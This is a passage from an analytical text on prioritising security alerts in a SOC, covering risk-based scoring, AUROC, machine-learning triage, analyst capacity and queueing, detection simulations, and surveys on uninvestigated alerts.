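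Rule level scores 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.75 for high. Accumulation scores 0 for a single alert in the surrounding minute, 0.5 for three and 1 for five or more. Variety scores 0 if only one rule fired on the account or machine within half an hour before or after the alert, 0.5 for two rules and 1 for three or more. The weights are 10%, 40% and 50%, in that order, roughly the averages that Uetz and colleagues found when they used only these three hypotheses. The counts include some alerts that the table leaves out.

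| Alert | Severity | Alerts in the minute | Rules in the hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's laptop: remote-control tool (false) | High | 3 | 3 | 0.775 |
| Clerk: sign-in from a new country (true) | Medium | 1 | 3 | 0.550 |
| Clerk: mail rule hides replies (true) | Low | 1 | 3 | 0.525 |
| Clerk: payslips downloaded (true) | Low | 1 | 3 | 0.525 |
| Company's own scanner: port scan (false) | Medium | 5 | 1 | 0.450 |
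| Server: outdated Java (false) | High | 1 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Trainee: wrong passwords (false) | Low | 1 | 1 | 0.025 |

The sign-in, for instance, scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. An analyst with time for three alerts would open the one for the administrator's laptop and two of the clerk's. If the alerts were sorted by severity instead, the analyst would open those for the laptop, the outdated Java, and either the sign-in or the scanner, which tie.

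The administrator's laptop ranks first either way, because an administrator installing tools in the middle of the night looks much like an intruder, and the score doesn't reflect who asked for the work.

### Measuring a ranking with AUROC

Uetz and colleagues compare rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true alerts above a cut-off against the share of false alerts above it, as the cut-off moves from the top of the list to the bottom. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0.5, and one that puts every false alert first scores 0.

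The seven alerts make 12 pairs of a true and a false alert. In the combined ranking, each of the clerk's three alerts ranks above three of the four false ones and below the laptop alert, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. With severity alone, the sign-in alert ranks above the trainee's and ties with the scanner's, and the two low-severity alerts each tie with the trainee's. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 2.5/12, or 0.21, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a random order.

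AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it can be compared across organisations. For the same reason, it can make a ranking look better than it is. At an AUROC of 0.92, a true alert still ranks below 8% of the false ones on average. The employer has 3,997 false alerts in its queue, so about 320 of them would rank above the average true alert, which is more than the analysts can open.

### Results on eight datasets

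Uetz and colleagues used alerts from the real company network described earlier and from four test networks with simulated users and attacks. Three of the test networks supplied two datasets each, from different detection products. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for severity and for the weighted combination of all five hypotheses.

| Dataset | Length | Alerts | Share true | Severity | Combination |
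|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE, Sigma | 27 days | 1,819 | 3% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Company network, Falco | 6 days | 15,060 | 12% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AIT, Wazuh | 4 days | 23,116 | 33% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AIT, Suricata | 4 days | 9,186 | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| SOCBED, Sigma | 95 minutes | 172 | 21% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SOCBED, Suricata | 85 minutes | 170 | 81% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| APT29, Sigma | 19 minutes | 13,861 | 98% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
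| APT29, Suricata | 11 minutes | 453 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Ranking by severity averages 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.21. It is almost perfect on two datasets and no better than chance on two others, and an organisation can't easily tell in advance which kind of network it has. The combination averages 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.09. It does slightly worse than severity on two datasets but doesn't perform badly on any.

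Variety is the best single hypothesis, scoring 0.87 (standard deviation 0.17), followed by accumulation at 0.81 (0.23). Aperiodicity scores 0.57 and rarity 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 0.37, so neither reliably beats chance on its own.

Rarity ranked alerts poorly, even though attacks are rare, because a single attack can raise thousands of alerts of the same type. In the AIT data from Wazuh, nearly a third of all alerts were web server errors that the attack caused within two minutes, and the one-minute version of the rarity score ranked almost every true alert below the false ones. Exabeam's *Alert Priority*, which documents a commercial triage product, lists an alert type's rarity and its first appearance in 30 days among the signals that set priority. The test suggests that rarity needs to be combined with other signals, but it doesn't refute Exabeam's design, since rarity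 improved with longer windows and none of the datasets covered 30 days.

To choose the weights, Uetz and colleagues tried 1,001 combinations on each dataset. They scored each dataset with the average of the weights that had worked best on the other seven, so that no dataset helped set its own weights. The datasets aren't fully independent, though, because the other seven often include a second dataset from the same simulated attack. On average, variety got 44% of the weight, accumulation 24%, severity 12%, and rarity and aperiodicity 10% each.

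The gain is largest at the top of a list with few true alerts, where it matters most. If analysts open only the top 10% of the DEDALE alerts, they see 50 of the 51 true ones when the list is ranked by the combination and about eight when it is ranked by severity. For the AIT alerts from Suricata, the figures are 43 of 44 and about 29.

### What the test leaves out

Seven of the eight datasets come from test networks, where simulated users repeat a small set of activities, unlike real employees. The eighth comes from a company network and gave some of the best results, but it had only six types of alert and its attack was also simulated. Four datasets last less than two hours, and in one of them 98% of the alerts are true, far more than in a normal queue. Leaving those four out raises the average to 0.99, so they did not inflate the result.

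Uetz and colleagues also assume that every alert takes the same time to triage. In practice, an analyst may close a scanner's alert in seconds and spend an hour on the clerk's. A better ranking puts more alerts like the clerk's near the top, so analysts who use it may get through fewer alerts in a day.

The scores also ignore how valuable the machine or account is. Uetz and colleagues left this out on purpose, because such weights are subjective and they could easily have favoured machines they knew to be under attack. An organisation that wants to limit damage should add them. Suppose an alert on a laptop has a 5% chance of being real and one on the payment server has a 2% chance. Using the earlier figures, a quick response to a real attack averts $20,000 of damage on the laptop and $200,000 on the server. Opening the laptop's alert is therefore worth $1,000 on average and opening the server's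 is worth $4,000, so the server's alert should come first even though it is more likely to be false.

The most serious limit is that the 0.92 average relies on later alerts, because the software counts alerts in a time window centred on the one being ranked. When it can use only earlier alerts, the average drops to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. Uetz and colleagues consider this drop manageable, which seems generous.

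The loss occurs because each alert is scored before later ones arrive, as the clerk's account shows. At 03:12 the sign-in is the only alert, so it scores 0.05. The mail rule scores 0.275 at 03:20, because two rules have now fired, and only the download at 03:31 reaches 0.525. It would be better to score each alert at once and recalculate the earlier scores whenever a new alert fires. The sign-in would then rise to 0.55 at 03:31. Microsoft's ranking similarly recalculates an incident's score each time the incident gains an alert, typically within five seconds. Waiting half an hour before scoring anything would also fix the problem, but the average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's figures for 2025 reached another system in about that time.

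An intruder who knows about the scoring could space out the steps so that no two fall within the same hour. A single step often sets off several rules at once, which makes this tactic harder, but working slowly would probably still lower the intruder's rank.

### The employer's 280 openings

An AUROC has to become a number of alerts before it is useful to the employer. Assume that the scores of true and false alerts each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that the true ones are on average d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random true score and a random false score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

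AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to d = 0.82, and 0.92 corresponds to d = 1.99.

The next step is to find, for each ranking, the score that exactly 280 of the 4,050 alerts exceed. Ranking by severity puts 6.7% of the false alerts (267) and 25% of the true ones (13) above the cutoff. Ranking by the combination puts 6.1% of the false alerts (244) and 67% of the true ones (36) above it.

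| Ranking | AUROC | True alerts opened | True alerts unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 4 | 49 |
| Severity | 0.72 | 13 | 40 |
| Combination, earlier alerts only | 0.75 | 15 | 38 |
| Variety alone | 0.87 | 28 | 25 |
| Combination | 0.92 | 36 | 17 |

Ranking alerts by the combination instead of by severity lets the same analysts find almost three times as many true alerts for the same amount of work. They still leave 17 true alerts unopened, and most of the alerts they open are false.

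These numbers are rough. Severity has only a few levels, so its scores can't follow a bell curve, and two rankings with the same AUROC can differ a lot at the top of the list. The estimate of 36 true alerts may also be too high, because the automatic blocks have already removed the most obvious attacks. If the combination's AUROC on this queue were only 0.83, one standard deviation below its average, the analysts would open about 23 true alerts.

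### Learning from analysts' decisions

After some months of operation, a SOC also has a record of what its analysts did with each alert they opened. A model can learn from that record to predict what they would do with a new alert.

The security company Sophos, which monitors other organisations' networks, has twice tried to rank alerts. *That Escalated Quickly* (Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with more than 200 inputs, trained on the labels that Sophos' analysts produced while investigating alerts. On real data, the model suppressed 54% of false positives while keeping 95.1% of the alerts that needed action. It also cut the time to respond to incidents that needed action by 22.9%. Losing about one in twenty of the important alerts is a serious drawback, though, and at the employer it would mean missing two or three true alerts a day.

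The later system, described by Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, instead bases its inputs on the idea that analysts will probably treat an alert as they treated similar ones. Two alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour or if they come from the same customer and share an account, machine or address.

For a sign-in like the clerk's, the software works out how often analysts opened an investigation after alerts of that kind over the past day, week and month, both at this customer and at all customers. It does the same for each account, machine or address in the alert and keeps the highest rate. It also calculates how often analysts labelled such alerts malicious, and how long ago this kind of alert last appeared. A few inputs come from the alert itself, such as how late in a typical attack the behaviour would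 occur.

The model uses recent rates of analysts' decisions to estimate the probability that an analyst would add the alert to an investigation. The software closes the alert if the estimate is below a threshold and otherwise ranks it for the analysts. Because the rates are recent, the ranking can change within minutes of an analyst's verdict, without anyone retraining the model.

Over six months of live use, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its false negative rate at 1.36% by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. By the usual definition, this means the system closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation.

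Most of those mistakes did no harm, because the attack behind the closed alert also raised others that the system kept. In two cases the attack raised no other alert that the system kept, and people discovered the missed events later. Both misses resulted from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only attacks found through the sample or by a customer.

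At the same rates, the employer would close about 2,470 alerts and lose fewer than one true alert a day. But 1,580 would remain, more than five times what the analysts can open, so the employer would still need to rank them well. The rates also might not hold for the employer, because Sophos filters its alerts heavily beforehand, and analysts investigated 13% of those in the study, while only 1.3% of the employer's alerts are true.

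In tests on past alerts, the model's AUROC was 0.93. This score measures how well the model predicts analysts' decisions, whether or not those decisions were correct, so it is not comparable with the 0.92 for risk-based alerting. Much of the model's performance comes from counting how often each kind of alert had turned out malicious. On the public AIT alerts, with about 95% of alerts removed, the model missed 9.0% of the attack alerts, while a lookup of those rates alone missed 12.4%.

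### Alerts that produce no labels

A model of this kind can learn only from alerts that someone opened. Suppose the employer has sorted its queue by severity for a year and then trains a model on its analysts' verdicts. Each day the analysts opened about 13 true alerts, mostly from rules with high severity labels, and left 40 other true alerts unopened. The model gets many examples of the first group and none of the second, so it will tend to rank the second group low again. Analysts then don't open those alerts, and the next round of training has the same gap.

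The problem gets worse if the SOC closes its leftover alerts in bulk at the end of the day and records them as harmless. For true alerts, the training data then contains 40 wrong labels for every 13 correct ones.

Even without bulk closing, alerts that nobody has reviewed can look like alerts that analysts have reviewed and dismissed. The system that Turcotte and colleagues describe sets the investigation rate for a kind of alert to zero when there are no past decisions to count. A rule whose alerts nobody has ever opened therefore gets the same rate as a rule whose alerts analysts opened a hundred times and always closed, although other inputs may distinguish the two.

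Turcotte and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to give every rule an assumed history. If every rule starts as though analysts had opened ten of its alerts and investigated one, the rule whose alerts no one has opened has a rate of 1/10, or 10%, and the rule with a hundred harmless alerts has a rate of 1/110, or 0.9%. The unopened rule then ranks higher until analysts have looked at enough of its alerts to justify moving it down.

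Sophos also removes the alerts that the model closed from the training data, so the model doesn't learn from its own output. This step alone would distort the sample. In the study's data, it raised the share of alerts that analysts had investigated from 13% to 34%. So Sophos also sends analysts some of the alerts that the model would have closed, drawn from every kind of alert, and trains the model on their verdicts. An organisation that leaves alerts unopened for lack of time can do the same by having analysts open a small random sample from below the cut-off.

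Analysts' clicks can't replace such a sample, because a model trained on them would learn to repeat the ranking the analysts were shown. Freitas and colleagues found that Defender users kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions. Incidents that only Microsoft's ranking put in the top ten drew 56% more interaction than incidents that only a ranking by severity put there. But the screen listed incidents in Microsoft's order, so analysts may have opened those incidents partly because they were at the top.

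Microsoft keeps triage outcomes out of its formula for a similar reason. It has built, but not switched on, a way for customers to adjust the weights with feedback. Six negative votes in a row would halve a component's weight, and further votes would change nothing. A run of hasty verdicts could therefore push an alert down the queue but could not remove its score.

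## Setting the cut-off to the analysts' capacity

The employer's analysts have time to open 280 alerts a day, so the cut-off falls at the 280th alert in order of priority. They work ten shifts a day, each with seven hours left for alerts after handovers and breaks, which gives 4,200 minutes. At 15 minutes an alert, that is enough time for 280 alerts, or 7% of the queue of 4,050.

The employer stops at 280 alerts because it has run out of analysts, well before the alerts stop being worth opening. On the bell curves that put 36 true alerts above the cut-off, an alert right at the cut-off still has a 3.8% chance of being real. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour, so that opening an alert costs $15. If a real alert lets the analyst prevent $20,000 of damage, opening this one is worth $760 on average. Even if every attack raises ten alerts and any one of them would be enough to prevent the damage,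 opening this one is worth about $76, which is still more than the $15 it costs.

Covering ten shifts a day already takes a fairly big team, because 70 shifts a week requires 14 people working five days each, before allowing for holidays. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common answer to how many full-time people it takes to run a SOC was ten, which covers about seven shifts a day.

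The 15 minutes is an average over very different tasks. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey in which a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. The two averages are consistent if analysts close most false alerts quickly. At 75 minutes each, the 36 true alerts take 2,700 minutes, which leaves about six minutes for each of the 244 false ones. A team should measure its handling time, and measure it again after improving its ranking, because a queue with more true alerts at the top takes longer to work through.

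### Why a full schedule makes alerts wait

Alerts don't arrive at even intervals, and some take much longer to review than others. An analyst with just enough time for the day's alerts will sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes have six alerts waiting, and the idle minutes can't be saved for later.

The simplest queueing model shows how quickly the waiting grows. It assumes that one analyst takes alerts in order of arrival, that they arrive at random, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Then

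mean wait = handling time × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of the analyst's time that the alerts require. At 80% load and 15 minutes an alert, the mean wait is 15 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 60 minutes. At 95% it is 285 minutes, and at 100% it grows without limit.

Sharing one queue among several analysts shortens delays considerably, because an alert waits only until one of them is free. The employer's 70 analyst hours a day are enough to keep about three analysts on duty around the clock.

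| Load | Mean wait, one analyst | Mean wait, three analysts sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 135 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 95% | 285 minutes | 91 minutes |

Real waits are probably longer than those in the table. Alerts come in bursts, as they did when the captured server at the supercomputing centre began scanning. Handling times also vary more than in the model if a few alerts take 75 minutes and the rest take six, which raises the single analyst's mean wait at 80% load from 60 minutes to about 100.

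In the survey that Kohgadai reports, an alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up, although the median was 23. A 55-minute wait matters because the average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's figures reached a second system in 29 minutes.

The employer can't promise to open 280 alerts a day promptly with a team that can open exactly 280. It could instead set the cut-off for its promise at 80% of capacity, which is 224 alerts. Those contain about 33 true alerts, three fewer than the full 280 contain.

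The analysts can spend the other fifth of their time on alerts from just below the promised cut-off, leaving them whenever something more important arrives. The team then still opens about 280 alerts a day, and the least important ones are delayed. If the single analyst in the model is never idle but always takes the highest-ranked alert next, alerts in the top half of the workload wait only 30 minutes on average. For the employer, that top half is 140 alerts, including 28 of the 36 true alerts that the team opens.

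### What happens when the network grows

Suppose the employer buys a company of its own size and monitors both networks with the same ten shifts. The queue doubles to 8,100 alerts a day, and the number of true alerts doubles to 106. The analysts still open 280 a day, which is now the top 3.5% of the list.

Because those alerts are the top-ranked ones from a longer list, the analysts find more attacks than before. They open about 56 true alerts a day, up from 36, so a manager who counts attacks caught will see an improvement of more than 50%. But the share of true alerts that anyone opens has fallen from 67% to 53%, and the number unopened has nearly tripled, from 17 to 50.

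Doubling the team to 20 shifts a day would bring the share back to 67% and leave about 35 true alerts unopened. Reducing that number to 17 again would take nearly 50 shifts, because each additional analyst works further down the list, where true alerts are rarer.

Incident counts don't show this. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that the number of incidents handled had been the most reported SOC metric for ten years running, and 70% of respondents used it. It was also the top metric for setting SOC budgets. Crowley points out that a rising count is consistent with both an improving SOC and a worsening threat. It is also consistent with a SOC that is falling behind, as the employer's is here.

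### Recall within a budget of false positives

When a team can't open every alert, a useful measure of a detector is the share of attacks the team finds before false positives use up its day. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint dated November 2026, Canale measures detection this way in a simulation, with a limit of ten false positives a day. He or she sorts a system's alerts from the highest score down and counts the attack cases found before the false positives exceed the limit.

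Canale modelled the simulated company on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 laptops and workstations, 166 production machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day in total. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. Each system had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began, and the main results are averages over ten such simulated worlds.

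Relative to the number of events, a limit of ten false positives a day is as strict as the 244 that the employer's analysts open. Both come to about 24 false positives per million events.

| Detection method | False positives a day | Attack cases found, all alerts | Attack cases found within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
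| Combined signals, rare ones weighted up | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, linked across systems | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures have the highest recall in the table when analysts read every alert. But even with a limit of 100 false positives a day, they find only 1% of the attacks. A buyer who compared products by detection rate alone would choose the product least suited to this team.

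The combining methods keep a running risk for each person, machine or program. A signal of weight w raises the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 produce a risk of 0.75, enough for an alert. In the versions in the table, a rule that fires 90 times a day gets a tenth of its original weight. This discount cut false positives to 30 a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount for frequent rules, without reducing recall.

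The last row adds links between machines and accounts. A signal about one also passes 40% of its weight to the others that appear with it in the logs. Signals don't pass through very well-connected machines or accounts, because that would raise risk scores across much of the company. If the payroll clerk's stolen account opens a session on a server and a strange program starts there, each signal raises the risk of both the account and the server.

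Canale tested what the links contribute by removing them and keeping the same signals and attacks. Among 121 attack cases that left traces in more than one layer of the infrastructure, such as both the administrators' tools and the production machines, recall within the budget was 0.81 with the links and 0.62 without. Among the 238 cases confined to a single layer, it was 0.66 with the links and 0.63 without. As expected, the links help with attacks that span layers and hardly at all with the rest. The links also depend on good records. Without the inventory of who owns which device, the software treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, and the unlinked method raised 64% more false positives.

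Then Canale multiplied the employees and traffic by ten. False positives from signatures rose from about 4,600 a day to 65,000. One of the better pipelines, which sends severe alerts about running programs straight to analysts and combines the rest, found 62% of attacks within the budget at the original size and 32% at ten times the size. The same pipeline scored 56% in the main comparison, so the 62% is uncertain by several points. Detection fell because there was ten times as much noise but still only ten places in the budget. Computing costs were not the obstacle, since every detector cost less than $0.0003 per million events.

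The employer's bell curves give a similar result. If the employer's false alerts grew tenfold while its attacks stayed the same, the analysts would open 31% of the true alerts instead of 67%. The close match is partly luck, because Canale counts attack cases and the employer counts alerts. Still, both calculations suggest that a ranking that is good enough for one network may not be for a much larger one.

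The simulation favours the methods it tests. Every layer keeps logs, and every record carries the identifiers needed to link it to others. The simulated company of 200 people faces about 35 attacks a day, far more than any real company would. Canale also wrote the design that the simulation evaluates. For these reasons, the unfavourable results, such as the loss of recall at ten times the size, are more convincing than the favourable ones.

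Results on real login data were poor. The Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 58 days of authentication records, about a billion events, which include activity by hired attackers. The baselines' alarms about new combinations of user and machine went off 32,000 times a day, because legitimate staff log in to unfamiliar machines all the time. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, Canale's pipelines raised only one alert that found the attackers, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The data contained only one kind of log, so the pipelines had nothing to link. An organisation whose SIEM receives little besides logins shouldn't expect much from linking until it collects other kinds of logs.

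### A rank or a score

The employer sets the cut-off by rank, so analysts open the top 280 alerts. It could instead set the cut-off by score, so that analysts open every alert above, say, 0.7, however many there are.

A fixed score threshold doesn't keep the analysts' workload steady. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others, the better pipelines averaged between 8.7 and 11 false positives a day, close to the target of ten. But each went over ten in two to four of the seven worlds. A software update or a reorganisation can easily push false positives over the target on a real network too.

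A cut-off by rank keeps the workload steady but doesn't adjust when a day brings more serious alerts. If a large attack raises 300 high-scoring alerts, the top 280 may all belong to it, and analysts would then miss a second intruder elsewhere. It is sensible to use the rank on ordinary days and also set a high score above which somebody must open every alert, even if that means phoning an analyst at home.

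### How many alerts go uninvestigated

Several surveys report what share of alerts nobody investigates, and companies that sell a remedy paid for most of them. Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey that Kohgadai reports. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) notes that the survey's figures are self-reported. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) explains that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed practitioners in North America for another AI company. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat detection, ran the largest survey, and Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren’t Boosting Resilience* gives its alert figures.

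| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, 2026 | 250 | Mean near 1,000, median about 100 | Mean 28%, median 22% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | Mean 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra, 2026 | 1,450 | Mean 2,992 | 63% |
| SANS, 2026 | 444 | Not reported | Not reported |

Part of the gap between 28% and 63% comes from the size of the organisations. Half of Prophet's respondents get about 100 alerts a day or fewer, which a handful of analysts can plausibly open. The averages in the other two surveys are in the thousands.

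The surveys also seem to define an investigation differently. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in Ponemon's survey has seven people handling its 4,330 daily alerts. Investigating 37% of them means about 1,600 a day, or 229 per person. That leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, compared with Prophet's average of 75 minutes. Either software did most of the investigating or the respondents counted a glance as an investigation. The wording also varies. CIO Dive describes the 37% as alerts that enterprises "detect and investigate", while Vectra's 63% are alerts that go "unaddressed". A team that closes half its alerts with an automatic rule could reasonably answer these questions in three different ways.

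Vectra's results over time suggest that respondents are partly estimating from memory. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* describes an earlier edition, in which analysts received 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them, so they handled about 1,480. If they could still handle 1,480 of the 2,992 alerts in the 2026 edition, only about half would go unaddressed, but respondents reported 63%. The respondents and their teams may have changed, or people who feel overloaded may tend to estimate "about two thirds".

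The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is another common source for such figures. Crowley's 2026 survey, sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai, doesn't report the share of alerts that go uninvestigated. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which summarises a paper sponsored by another vendor, states that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It attributes this figure to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's report on that survey doesn't contain it. In the abstract of the summarised paper, Fuchs (2026) says only that this happens in many organisations and doesn't attribute it to the survey.

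Another question in Prophet's survey comes closer than these shares to measuring how many attacks a team misses. In it, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data at risk, caused downtime or disrupted the business. For 34%, this had happened at least three times in a year. These figures can't be turned into a rate, because they cover only the cases that somebody later traced back to an alert, and large organisations have more alerts to trace. But they do show that the alerts below the cut-off aren't all harmless.

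### What to do when there are too many alerts

An overloaded team can retune its rules, merge alerts, raise the cut-off, hire more analysts or automate some of the work. The table estimates what each option would do for the employer, whose analysts now open 36 of the 53 true alerts in their queue. The assumptions are invented, but the differences between the rows give an idea of the size of each effect.

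| Choice | Assumed change | True alerts opened | What the employer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retune rules | Half the false alerts and three true ones disappear | 40 | Attacks that the old rules would have caught |
| Merge alerts | Two related alerts take 20 minutes together | 40 | Separate decisions on each alert |
| Raise the cut-off | Analysts open 224 alerts | 33 | Three true alerts, for shorter waits |
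| Hire | Ten more shifts a day | 43 | Ten shifts' pay |
| Automate | Software gathers the facts, saving five minutes an alert | 40 | Some of the analyst's own checking |

Retuning is usually the first thing to try, since a rule that fires on every backup helps nobody. But it only frees time if it removes alerts that analysts would have opened. If the noisy rule's alerts already rank below the cut-off, deleting them makes the dashboard look better but does not reduce the analysts' workload. The employer would also lose the rule's three true alerts, or the chance of finding them later.

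Retuning can also fit the rules too closely to known attacks. In Canale's simulation, tuned rules found 85% of attacks whose type existed at the time of tuning, but 22% of those whose type was added later. With signals linked across systems, recall still fell from 97% to 30%. Some teams switch rules off. In Prophet's survey, 40% had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Unopened alerts stay in the SIEM, where an analyst can find them after something else goes wrong. Disabling a rule removes that option, even though it lowers the share of alerts left uninvestigated.

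Merging puts the clerk's sign-in, mail rule and download into one case, so an analyst looks up the clerk's travel plans once instead of three times. But one wrong decision then closes all three. Merging can also hide an intruder on a machine that raises false alarms every day, because the new alert joins a case that analysts are used to closing. Canale regards merging as necessary for the linked method, which opened 4.3 cases for an analyst per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for tuned rules. Without merging, false cases would fill the analysts' day at a realistic number of attacks. The simulation didn't merge alerts into incidents, so the savings from merging remain untested.

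Raising the cut-off is the quickest change and the easiest to reverse, and the harm it does depends entirely on how well the alerts are ranked. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes teams that stay within budget by closing most alerts automatically and trusting severity labels for the rest. It gives badly configured cloud storage as an example of what they miss. Such misconfigurations are mostly rated low severity, but attackers who already have a foothold have repeatedly exploited them.

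Letting the backlog grow instead of raising the cut-off only postpones the loss. Canale tested the equivalent choice for detection software that can't keep up at busy hours. Queueing events lost nothing but put the software hours behind, while dropping events lost a proportional share of attacks. Discarding only performance records, which made up 14% of the events and had no measurable value for detection, left recall unchanged. A team should likewise decide in advance which alerts to abandon if it falls behind, instead of letting the oldest ones expire.

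Hiring gives up the least coverage, but it is slow and its returns fall quickly.

| Shifts a day | Alerts opened | True alerts opened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 28 |
| 10 | 280 | 36 |
| 20 | 560 | 43 |
| 40 | 1,120 | 48 |
| 145 | 4,050 | 53 |

Analysts find more than half of the true alerts in the first five shifts and only five in the last 105. The SANS Institute summary makes a similar calculation for a company with 4,500 alerts a day, which would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. This is a fair argument against opening every alert, which no team with a usable ranking needs to do. The employer's realistic choice is whether to add ten shifts to find seven more true alerts a day, which is probably justified on the earlier assumptions about damage.

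Getting approval for those shifts may be harder than justifying them. Crowley also surveyed 69 security executives in 2026. They named staffing as the main limit on funding their priorities, citing headcount caps, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. Money for technology comes through faster, which may be one reason teams buy another detector when they already have more alerts than they can open.

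Software can save time by looking up the clerk's travel plans and recent logins before the analyst opens the alert, while leaving the decision to the analyst. In Prophet's survey, teams using AI reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average. Cutting the employer's 15 minutes per alert by a third would let the same ten shifts open 420 alerts, about 40 of them true. The gain in true alerts would be more than half the gain from doubling the team, if the vendor's figure holds and the analysts don't have to repeat the lookups. Letting software close alerts by itself would save far more time, but it could close a true alert that no person has seen.

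## Keeping analysts accurate when most alerts are false

Of the 280 alerts that the employer's analysts open in a day, 36 are true and 244 are false. The analysts recognise 32 of the true ones and wrongly dismiss the other four. Wrongly dismissing an alert can do more harm than never opening it, because the activity is then recorded as harmless, and the next analyst who notices something odd on the same account may rely on that record.

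Security staff usually blame such mistakes on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least four problems. Analysts may have too little time for each alert, learn to distrust alerts that are usually false, overlook attacks because attacks are rare, or tire over a shift. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of analysts, as it is of detectors, because an analyst who dismissed all 280 alerts unread would be right 87% of the time. The useful measure is the share of true alerts that analysts recognise, which at the employer is 32 out of 36, or 89%.

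### Too little time per alert

Most of the evidence on time comes from analysts' own reports. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases built from real alerts the SOC had received some weeks before. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, or about five minutes a case, to decide whether each alarm was true and explain why.

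Participants gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72 (83%), compared with about half expected from guessing. On the two cases the researchers classed as real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24. Most said afterwards that they had needed more time, and the researchers concluded that time pressure made analysts fixate on the first clue they found. But nobody got extra time, so the study can't show how much it would have helped. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and was very confident.

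The 83% is slightly uncertain because Moosmann and colleagues list one case, traffic from a Windows connection check, as a false alarm in their table but as a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is correct, the analysts were right 54 times, or 75%.

### Distrust learned from false alarms

An analyst who receives the alert for the payroll clerk's 03:12 sign-in may have already closed twenty similar alerts about people on holiday. It is reasonable to expect this one to be harmless too, and that is usually correct. But that expectation becomes dangerous when the analyst decides before looking at anything else.

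*‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Ten student interns working there as Tier 1 analysts each judged 80 alerts from a customer's network, some of which came from simulated attacks. One was a JA3 alert, a type meant to identify malware by how it opens an encrypted connection. The interns had seen many false JA3 alerts, and two dismissed this one, which was real. Another said that "JA3 is never interesting for us" but escalated it after finding further evidence.

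This shows that learned distrust can lead an analyst to dismiss an alert, but not how often it does. To measure the effect, researchers have to vary the share of false alarms and see whether people's judgement changes. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, did this with "impossible travel" alerts, which flag an account that has signed in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false alarms. For the other, 86% were, close to the 87% that the employer's analysts see.

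According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the software and data, the researchers randomly assigned 51 people to the two groups, and each judged 50 alerts. The 25 people in the group with 50% false alarms saw 25 true alarms each, while the 26 in the group with 86% false alarms saw seven. Participants had no time limit, and the median time was 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds an alert.

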